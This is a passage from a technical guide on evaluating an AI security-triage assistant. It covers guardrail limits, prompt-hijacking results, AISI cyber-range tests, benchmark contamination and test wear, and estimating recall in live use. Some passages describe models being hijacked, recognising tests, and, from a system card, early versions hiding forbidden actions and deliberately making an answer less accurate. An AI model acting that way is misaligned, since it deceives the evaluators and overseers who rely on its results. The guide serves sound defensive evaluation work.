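6. If the search succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that only long programs can output. That is impossible, so the checker never accepts the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many prompts.

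Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the six steps. The checker can't prove a statement about the length of computer programs, but a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would output it. Step 5 also assumes that a program can go through the prohibited prompts one by one. A guardrail that could identify them the same way could block them all.

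The conclusion is also false if taken literally, because a guardrail with the single rule "block everything" is finite and no prompt gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, so a sensible version of the claim has to be about guardrails that let legitimate work through, but the proof does not include that condition.

Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of the prohibited ones exists in principle. Vassilev gives a separate proof for this case, but in one branch of it the statement in step 4 is false for every prohibited prompt, so a checker that rejects the statement has made no mistake. He is more convincing when he observes that a current model accepts so many possible prompts that nobody has the resources to test them all.

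The conclusion may well be right anyway. A request can be phrased in endless ways, and the results from Nasr and colleagues and from the hijacking competition suggest that determined people find a way past most defences. These results are empirical, though, and a better defence could in principle change them.

Even a valid proof would show only that a successful prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it. Participants in the competition succeeded against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so neither was fully robust. But they needed an average of about 12 attempts per success against the Gemini model and 200 against the Claude model. Vassilev accepts this distinction and notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding such prompts. In a news release from NIST, where he works, he describes the goal as making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The testers'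 hours per success are useful as a rough estimate of that cost.

Vassilev also counts access controls and approval steps as guardrails, but unlike filters that interpret text, these check a short list of actions. If the triage assistant has no credentials that can disable an account, no wording of an alert will let it do so. With 12 tools and three levels of access, the company can test all 36 combinations. Permissions can still fail through a software fault or misconfiguration, and they don't prevent misuse of an action that the assistant needs, such as closing an alert.

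His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails to stop them, and limiting the damage so that the organisation can recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

### Attackers' models improve too

Attacks also take less effort as attackers get better tools. The UK's AISI measures how well AI models can carry out attacks on their own. One measure is the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

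AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks with no defenders. Zero Energy, which AISI built later with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has much stronger protection and no planted way in.

| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
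| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Mythos Preview results come from a later build of a model that AISI had tested in April. The earlier build had not solved Cooling Tower, so an attacker's abilities can change without a new model name, just as a defender's can.

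AISI's Zero Energy cybersecurity test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for that model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median cost of a successful attack was therefore about 60% lower with the newer model.

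The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse and one Windows security feature were turned off. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies use. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human assistant could make the models more effective.

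Because the range had no security team, the results don't show whether the example company's triage assistant would have caught the intrusion, but they do bear on how quickly the company has to react. Version B's extra flags created a queue in which a new alert eventually waited more than four days. An attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra in its median run would have finished long before an analyst opened that alert. A detection-time limit that the company set when intrusions took weeks may therefore be out of date, even if the company still meets it.

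Tests by human attackers become outdated for the same reason. If two testers failed to hijack the assistant in 40 hours last winter, that result reflects the tools they had then. Engadget reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The example company would therefore need to repeat its adaptive tests with current attack tools even when its own system has not changed.

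## How test suites wear out and how to renew them

A test suite can also lose its value even when attackers' methods stay the same. It is saturated when the versions being compared all score too high for the suite to separate them. It is contaminated when a model saw the test cases during training. As models improve, faulty cases, such as an attack with the wrong expected answer, can become the main source of failures. A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Companies can also make a suite less useful by repeatedly tuning their prompts and filters against the same cases.

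The right remedy depends on which problem a suite has. Adding harder cases helps with saturation but doesn't fix faulty ones, and a company that adds hard cases without checking them may just be adding more faulty cases.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are bunched at a low score, they call it stagnation, because a better kind of model could still pull ahead. To measure this bunching, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get R, then calculate exp(−R²), which is 1 for a tie and close to 0 for a clear gap.

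By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the benchmarks had private data.

The index depends heavily on how it counts test cases. By default it counts a suite of n cases as only √n cases, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. For versions A and B, which caught 95% and 96% of 500 attacks, the default gives 0.97, or "very high" saturation, while counting all 500 cases gives 0.56, or "moderate". When Akhtar and colleagues switched to counting every case, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for judging a single suite.

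A company with its own suite can use a simpler sign of wear, the number of cases on which the two versions differ. For versions A and B, that number was 29. If it fell to ten, even a split of eight to two in favor of one version could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

A benchmark can be saturated for some models and still be useful for others. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges Anthropic gave it, in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. In the cost-limited tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the weakest model solved only 26% of the challenges, so a company choosing among cheap models could still learn something from Cybench.

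Comparing strong models on a saturated benchmark can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview. This helped make the two models seem similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks.

A saturated suite can still detect losses. If version A catches all 40 credential theft cases and a new version misses 12, the problem is obvious. The company should stop using these cases to choose the best version, but keep them as a regression test.

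### Contamination

The best-documented case of contamination comes from programming. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report from a public software project and must write a fix, which the project's own tests check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers reviewed in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this set.

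OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to get them to reveal what they remembered. Another model judged how much specific information they produced, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and its fix, including the line numbers.

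This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but not how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't explicitly specified in the problem description. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark.

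In security tests, a useful sign of contamination is that a model scores well without any evidence to investigate. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from the Splunk competition without the logs or any tools.

| Model | Points with logs and tools | Points with the question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
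| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

The spread in scores suggests that some models remembered the answers. If the answers were just easy to guess, Terra and Fable 5 should have done about as well as Opus 4.8 and Sol. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the spread doesn't show how the models came to know the answers, but it makes Opus 4.8's 1.8-point lead over Terra poor evidence that it investigates better. The researchers recommend checks such as rewording the questions, keeping some cases private and using new incidents.

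A private suite is safer than a public one, but the company still sends its test cases to the provider every time it runs them, so its contract should bar the provider from training on them. The company can also put a canary string, a unique meaningless sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers who respect canary strings remove files containing them from their training data, and a model that can complete the string was probably trained on a file that contained it.

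The example company has a more immediate problem because its assistant can search past incidents. If the company turns one of these incidents into a test case, the assistant may find the analysts' report on it and copy the verdict. In each test, the company should hide all records dated after the alert. If recall then drops sharply, the earlier score partly measured the assistant's ability to look up answers.

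### Faulty cases

OpenAI also examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, which made these problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve:

- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of one particular solution, such as the name of a function that the description never mentioned.
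- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one case, the original fix addressed three bugs and the description covered only one.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which were ones a strong model often failed. It shows how faulty problems come to make up most of the remaining failures. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, so little room was left for real improvement. A score well above 83.6% would have suggested contamination.

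In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

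These figures imply that models passed many broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored between 66% and 73%, depending on which count is right, so at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. One reason is that some tests checked too little to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. A company that reviews only the cases its assistant fails would miss these faults, so it should also check a random sample of the cases the assistant passes.

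Security benchmarks have similar problems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight of them, containing 48,662 questions, and flagged 1,140 questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. Software that searched reference sources checked 998 of these and confirmed that 238 official answers (23.8%) were wrong, but found that 653 were right. Disagreement between models and the answer key is therefore useful for finding questions to review, but it isn't enough to justify changing an answer without checking it.

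The software that ran the questions and scored the answers caused larger errors. One benchmark, SecEval, allowed only five tokens per answer, but Microsoft's Azure service required a limit of at least 16 for GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% rather than zero only because a few error messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of its calculation, so Gemma 4 scored 100% after giving only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct.

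A model update can also break test software. One benchmark stopped reading at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. The example company could get a misleadingly low score for the same reason if it moved to a model that reasons before answering by default, as Claude Haiku 5.5 does.

Berriche and colleagues also rescored all ten models with a standard set of prompts, limits and scoring rules. Nine of the models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Some of the rules are debatable, such as using a language model to read the answers, so the new rankings aren't necessarily right. But the changes show that a published ranking can depend on details that few buyers would think to check.

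Attack tests can be faulty. *AgentDojo*, the framework CAISI used for its hijacking tests, includes a task in which the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the attacker's text replaces the information needed to pay it. An agent that correctly ignores the attack still fails the task. A company comparing guardrails on such cases could mistake this failure for over-blocking.

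Other cases break because something they depend on changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, stopped working after websites changed their layouts, addresses or functions. A security suite that looks up live internet addresses would have the same problem once an attacker's website disappeared. Saving the lookup result with the test case prevents this.

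### Auditing a private suite

AI agents can now do much of the work of checking benchmarks for faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of those on safety and alignment. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of the 56 major findings they checked and at least partly agreed with 91%, so the true rates may be lower. When the agent could also read logs of earlier attempts at the tasks, reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 findings, all from SWE-bench Verified.

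Evaluators should track the share of failures caused by faulty test cases, because it grows as models improve. Suppose ten of the company's 500 attacks have the wrong expected answer, so every good version fails them. Those ten cases account for 10% of the failures of an early version that misses 100 attacks, but 50% of the failures of version B, which misses 20. The company's analysts can read 20 cases in an afternoon, so they should review every failure before each major comparison.

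The company can also run two dummy assistants that need no AI. One closes every alert and should fail every attack case, while the other flags every alert and should fail every harmless case. This check would have exposed a fault in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where the AI grader accepted an empty reply as correct if the expected answer was "N/A".

### Models that recognise a test

Test cases often contain details that real alerts lack, such as a server called "victim-01" or an attack that begins seconds after the log does. If a model detects from these details that it is being tested and takes more care than usual, its score will overstate how well it works in practice.

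To measure the effect, the company can take 200 attacks from its suite, replace the artificial details with realistic ones from its own network, and run both versions. Suppose recall is 95% on the original cases and 88% on the realistic ones. The model may have recognised the original cases as a test, or it may have learned that names like "victim-01" go with attacks. Either way, 88% is the better estimate of recall on real attacks. If the provider shows the model's reasoning, the company can also count how often it mentions a test, although a model could recognise one without writing it down.

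Some evidence suggests that models can adjust an answer to how people will judge it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that early versions sometimes took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them, in less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate. This is more serious than recognising a test, and the 0.001% figure doesn't measure how often models recognise one. Anthropic's automated tests had also failed to show how serious these versions' reckless behaviour could be, partly because long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in such tests.

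### Tuning against the same suite

A company can wear out a good test suite by using it too much. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good versions of the assistant's prompt, and chance makes their measured recall vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 1.5 points above its true recall. With 100 versions, the excess is about two points. The engineer has done nothing dishonest, but the excess is luck and will disappear in live use.

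Fixing individual failures can distort the score much more. If the engineer adds a line to the prompt for each of the 25 attacks that version A misses, recall on the suite could rise from 95% to 99% while the assistant remains just as likely to miss new attacks.

The final test needs a hidden set of cases, separate from the open set that engineers study and use for tuning. A growing gap between scores on the two sets is a sign of overfitting. If recall on the open set rises from 95% to 99% over six months while recall on the hidden set stays at 94%, the tuning has mostly fitted the system to the open cases.

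The hidden set wears out too if people keep looking at its scores, because they will keep the changes that raise them. In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Software calculates the score on both the open and the hidden set, without showing anyone the hidden score.
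2. If the scores are close, for example within about two points, the software reports only the open score. The engineer learns that the result holds up, and little else.
3. If they are further apart, the software reports the hidden score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the company replaces the hidden set.

The software also varies the two-point threshold slightly at random, so nobody can work out the hidden score by making many small changes. The method allows many tests as long as few of them reveal overfitting. However, its mathematical guarantees are useful mainly for hidden sets with many thousands of cases, which few security teams have.

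For a small hidden set, the company can use a simpler rule. It allows at most five tests, each of which returns only "pass" or "fail", and replaces the set after the first pass or the fifth test. Until then, the engineers know only that every earlier candidate failed, so they can't fit the next one to particular cases. If each test has at most a 1% chance of passing a bad candidate, the chance that a bad candidate passes in any of the five tests is at most 5%.

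The rule uses up many cases because every accepted update requires a new hidden set. A company could instead keep the set after a pass and replace it every quarter. But this makes the guarantee much weaker, because the engineers' next candidate can depend on which earlier ones passed. Five answers allow up to 31 different tests, which raises the upper limit on the error from 5% to 31%. The real risk is probably far smaller, since nobody is trying to exploit the answers, but the company can no longer put a useful number on it.

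### Turning incidents into test cases

New cases have to come from somewhere, and the company's own incidents are the most relevant source. After an incident, the team can build a test case in these steps:

1. Save the original alert, the logs that were available at the time, and the store of past incidents as it was then. Later evidence belongs in the answer key, not in the input.
2. Remove personal data and anything that reveals the verdict, such as a ticket titled "confirmed breach".
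3. Write down the correct verdict and the evidence that a good investigation should find.
4. Ask an analyst who did not work on the incident to solve the case from the saved input alone. If the evidence is insufficient, the case has the same fault as the SWE-bench problems whose tests required something that the description left out.
5. Add a harmless case that looks similar, such as an employee who really did log in from a new country. Otherwise, the suite rewards an assistant that flags every foreign login.
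6. Run the dummy assistants, and record the date and source of the case.

Variations on one incident are useful, but the company should keep them all in either the open set or the hidden set. If half of them are open, tuning on that half will also raise the score on the hidden half.

Testing on intrusions that version A missed biases the comparison in favor of version B, just as testing on attacks developed against version A does. The company should therefore select incidents without regard to the assistant's verdict, for example by taking every tenth confirmed intrusion. It should still add the missed intrusions to the open set, where engineers can learn from them.

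Adding more cases of the same kind does little to improve a test suite. Berriche and colleagues found that one general factor explained about 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 security tasks. Most tasks separated strong models from weak ones and measured little else. An incident with an unfamiliar log source or attack method is more useful than another variation on a common phishing email.

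### Rotating and retiring cases

When the company replaces a hidden set, it can move the old cases to the open set, where they are still useful for tuning and finding regressions. The open set will then keep growing, so the company needs a rule for removing cases.

The team has to set its rule for removing test cases before it sees how a new version performs. Suppose version B of an assistant catches 480 of 500 attacks. If the team reviews the 20 failures and removes ten as "unrealistic", recall rises from 96% to about 98% without any change to the assistant. Some of those removals may be justified, but the team might have removed ten different cases if it had been reviewing version A.

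A sensible rule is to remove a test case only if two analysts confirm that it is faulty without knowing which versions failed it, or if the system it involves no longer exists at the company. After removing a case, the company uses the stored results to recalculate the score of every version it wants to compare. If every version has passed a case for a year, the company can run it monthly instead of deleting it, since a model update could still cause a failure.

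### Linking old scores to new ones

Suppose the company builds a new suite of 500 harder attacks with the same mix of attack types. Version A had a recall of 95% on the old suite, and version B has 88% on the new one. Anyone who compared these figures would conclude that the update had lowered recall by seven percentage points.

The simplest solution is to run both versions on both suites while version A is still available.

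| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the old suite | 95% | 96% |
| Recall on the new suite | 85% | 88% |
| Log-odds on the old suite | 2.94 | 3.18 |
| Log-odds on the new suite | 1.73 | 1.99 |
| Extra difficulty of the new suite | 1.21 | 1.19 |

The first two rows are enough to answer the immediate question, because version B has the higher recall on each suite. The company can use the other rows when it evaluates later versions only on the new suite.

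Adding a fixed number of points doesn't work in general for converting scores on the new suite to scores on the old one. Recall was ten points lower on the new suite for version A and eight points lower for version B, an average of nine. If version C then scores 90% on the new suite, adding nine points gives an estimate of 99% on the old one, but a version that scores 95% would get an impossible 104%.

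Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare results from different papers, avoids this. In its one-parameter form, also called the Rasch model, the probability that a version catches an attack depends only on the version's ability θ and the attack's difficulty b:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the same as ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b, where the left side is the log-odds of the probability p. The full model estimates a difficulty for every case, but as an approximation the company can give each suite a single difficulty and set the old suite's to zero. The new suite's difficulty is then about 1.2, based on the table. Version C has 90% recall on the new suite, which is a log-odds of 2.20, so its ability is 2.20 + 1.2 = 3.40. That corresponds to a recall of about 96.8% on the old suite.

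If the provider retires version A before the company has built the new suite, the company can't run version A on the new cases. It then needs anchor cases, which it keeps unchanged in both suites. Suppose there are 100 anchor cases, of which version A caught 90 and version C catches 93. The log-odds are 2.20 and 2.59, so version C is ahead by 0.39. Adding that to version A's 2.94 on the old suite gives 3.33 for version C, equivalent to a recall of 96.6% on that suite.

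This estimate is much less certain than it looks. If version C's three extra catches come from seven gains and four losses, the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 98%, before allowing for the uncertainty in version A's score. A hundred anchor cases are enough to reveal a large drop but not a loss of one point. The company should keep several hundred if it can, covering all attack types and including some cases that current versions miss. If a new version catches every anchor case, its log-odds are infinite and the method gives no estimate.

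### When linking fails

The Rasch model assumes that a harder suite is harder for every version, which is false if versions have different strengths. Version A catches 95% of all attacks, while version B catches 65% of credential theft cases and 99% of other attacks. If credential theft rises from 8% of the suite to 30%, and the cases are otherwise no harder, version A still scores 95% but version B falls from 96% to 89%. The new suite is therefore as difficult as the old one for version A but 1.1 logits harder for version B. No single conversion is right for both, so the company has to compare the versions separately on each type of attack.

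Linking through leaked anchor cases causes a different error, making a new version look better than it is. Anchors are the cases most likely to end up in training data or in someone's prompt because they stay in the suite longest. If a new version gains six points over its predecessor on the anchors but only one point on recent cases, the anchors have probably leaked. The company can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the anchors hidden and never using them for tuning.

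Linking also fails if the grader changed between the two suites and nobody regraded the stored outputs. In all these cases, the company should start a new series of scores with the new suite and leave the old series unchanged, because a gap in the record is less harmful than a conversion nobody can justify.

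## Measuring effectiveness in live operation

Even a well-maintained test suite contains only the attacks that someone thought to include. In live operation, the company sees its real alerts in their real proportions, along with conditions that suites usually leave out, such as the analysts' queue, broken log sources and employees who behave oddly for good reasons. Some measurements take almost no extra work. Analysts investigate every alert that version A flags, about 219 a day, so after a month they know its precision and how many harmless alerts it passes on.

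Recall is much harder to measure. When the assistant closes the alert for a real intrusion, nobody investigates, so the missed attack goes unlabeled and its record looks the same as those of thousands of harmless alerts.

### Verification bias

Suppose the company calculates recall from its tickets. Over 30 days, analysts confirm 570 intrusions among the flagged alerts, and an employee discovers one missed intrusion after noticing files disappearing. Recall appears to be 570 out of 571, or 99.8%, but there were actually 600 intrusions, so true recall is 95%. If attackers then change their methods and true recall falls to 84%, analysts will confirm 504 intrusions in a month with another 600. Recall calculated from the tickets will still be close to 100%, and the company may think there were simply fewer attacks.

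Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive check than people who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which a clinic scans 500 people for cancer:

- 100 people have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
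- 400 people have normal scans. Only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans probably do. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

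This correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. The equivalent assumption would be wrong in most SOCs, because an analyst who reopens a closed alert usually has a reason to suspect it. Reopening a random sample of closed alerts solves that problem.

### Auditing closed alerts at random

Version A closes about 9,780 alerts a day, and one of them is a real intrusion. If analysts check 300 random closed alerts a day for 30 days, they will check 9,000 of about 293,400, or 3%. They can expect to find about one of the 30 missed intrusions. Each one they find represents about 33 missed intrusions, so the estimate of recall depends heavily on chance.

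| Missed intrusions found in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 2 | 17% | 90% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 85% or less |

Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in medicine. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few missed cases.

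The audit also takes more time than the analysts have. At ten minutes per alert, 300 checks a day take 50 hours, and the analysts have 40 hours a day in total.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the number of labels needed depends on the base rate. If r is recall, b the base rate and w the standard error that the company will accept, a random sample of all alerts needs about this many labels:

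N = r(1 − r) / (w² × b)

Estimating a recall of 95% with a standard error of one percentage point requires 237,500 labeled alerts if 0.2% of alerts are attacks. If half of all alerts were attacks, 950 labels would be enough.

The example company's base rate may be too high. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts in a real SOC. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), they counted 24,000 to 134,000 a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include one intrusion, version A would miss one every 20 days, and the audit would find a missed intrusion about once in 21 months. Another 27% of that SOC's alerts came from failed attacks, so the company has to decide before the audit whether closing an alert for a failed attack counts as a miss.

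An audit gives a precise estimate of the negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that are harmless. This is about 99.99% for version A, but like accuracy, it would still be 99.8% for an assistant that closed every alert.

The auditors can also be wrong. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a study of computer memory forensics, distinguishes between a computer's "clean" label and its actual state, which only an independent check can establish. Such a check might compare every loaded program with a list of approved ones. An analyst who rereads the same alert and agrees with the assistant hasn't made an independent check, because they haven't examined the computer.

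### Checking doubtful cases more often

The company can find more misses by concentrating on closed alerts that look doubtful, for instance because the assistant had low confidence or its searches returned nothing. Some evidence supports the second sign. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test of AIDA, a triage system, on 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks. AIDA missed seven attacks, and four of those misses came from the only ten attack investigations in which at least one search returned nothing.

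Suppose a tenth of the closed alerts, or 978 a day, look doubtful. The company checks 200 of these and 100 of the other 8,802. It then has to weight each miss it finds among the doubtful alerts by 978/200, or about 5, and each miss among the others by 8,802/100, or about 88. The table shows what to expect over 30 days with 30 missed intrusions.

| Audit of 300 closed alerts a day | Misses found | Standard error of the estimated number of misses |
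|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9 | 31 |
| Weighted, if 70% of misses look doubtful | 4.4 | 29 |
| Weighted, if 90% of misses look doubtful | 5.6 | 19 |

Auditors find several times as many missed intrusions when they weight their sample toward alerts that the assistant closed with doubt, and each miss can become a test case. Weighting makes the estimate of the miss rate much more precise only if the assistant was doubtful about nearly all the intrusions it missed. Otherwise the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include an intrusion that the assistant closed with confidence.

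An estimate that skips the confident closures altogether leaves out every miss among them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, prove that a weighted estimate is unbiased under certain conditions, including that every possible error has some chance of selection. Their method divides cases into groups and samples the doubtful ones more heavily within each group. Compared with random sampling, it reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 9 on a set of handwritten digits but only 1.4 on credit defaults. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling doubtful cases more heavily without grouping them was slightly worse than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated overall error rates rather than recall, and none of their five public datasets involves security.

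### Incidents that come to light later

Some missed intrusions eventually come to light, for example when stolen data appears for sale. These cases are valuable because they are real attacks that got past every control, but they surface late. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. If the provider replaces its model every 60 days, the company could be using a model four versions newer by then.

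Recall estimates based on later findings are too high because some intrusions are never discovered. These findings also over-represent conspicuous attacks, since victims quickly notice ransomware, while a spy who copies emails may go unnoticed for years.

A less obvious bias favours the newest version, because people have had the least time to discover its misses. If the company knows of 20 misses by version A from last spring and one by version B from last month, it can't conclude that version B is better. A fairer comparison counts only the misses discovered within, say, 60 days of each alert.

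### Injecting known attacks

The company can also stage its own attacks, so that it knows which events should be detected. An internal team can carry them out, or the company can buy a breach-and-attack simulation tool, which runs prepared attacks automatically. Ten attacks a day for 30 days would measure a recall of 95% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The staged attacks also test the whole chain, from the logs and detection rules to the analyst who reads the alert. They can reveal kinds of attack that raise no alert, which an audit of closed alerts would miss.

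Injecting attacks measures recall on those attacks, which may differ from recall on real ones. *COHORT* (2026) describes the commercial tools as replaying curated playbooks. Like an unchanged test suite, a fixed playbook can't show that the assistant misses newer attack methods. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of research on incident response, calls it an open question how well simulated attacks represent real ones. Nearly all the systems it covers used simulations or attacks by testers.

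Fixed playbooks are better for comparing versions. *COHORT* kept the attacker the same before and after each change to the defence, so that it could attribute any difference in results to that change.

Attacks on production systems can disrupt daily work. According to *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025), companies are therefore more likely to run attack emulation tools in a representative copy of the system. That is safer, but the copy may lack the real queue and much of the everyday activity that hides an attack. After a test in either environment, the company should remove the injected attacks from the assistant's store of past incidents, or the assistant may learn to recognise the tool.

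| Source of evidence | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Precision and workload | Recall is far too high |
| Random audit | Misses among closed alerts | Finds too few to be precise |
| Weighted audit | The same, with more misses found | Depends on how well the signs of doubt work |
| Later incidents | Misses that became visible | Late, and favours noisy attacks |
| Injected attacks | Recall on chosen attacks | Real attacks may differ |

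### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, version B processes the same live alerts as version A, but its verdicts have no effect. Analysts already check everything version A flags, so the only extra work is checking the alerts that version B alone flags, of which there are at least 100 a day.

If the versions disagree as often as they did in the test suite, a 30-day shadow run with 600 intrusions would include about 20 that only version B flags and 14 that only version A flags. The shadow run would reveal 20 of version A's 30 misses with about 3,000 extra checks, while the random audit finds one with 9,000 checks.

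About ten intrusions that both versions miss would remain hidden. If the company calculated recall from the 590 it knows about, it would get 96.6% for version A and 97.6% for version B, each about 1.6 points too high. The difference between the versions would be nearly right, but both recall figures would be more inflated if the versions missed more of the same intrusions.

Examining where two models disagree can also reveal gains and losses that their totals hide. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) replayed historical alerts through a fixed classifier and one that kept learning from new labels. On one dataset of network alerts, recall was 36.1% for the fixed classifier and 40.3% for the learning one. The learning classifier caught 3,000 important alerts that the fixed one missed, but missed 40.1% of those the fixed one caught, or about 2,300. It also produced 151% more false positives. These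 were small conventional classifiers, and the labels marked important alerts rather than confirmed attacks, so the rates don't carry over to language models.

If the assistant uses tools, version B should have read-only access during a shadow run, because otherwise it could open a second set of tickets or disable an account. Version B also reads text written by attackers, so it needs the same guardrail as the live version.

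### Gradual rollout

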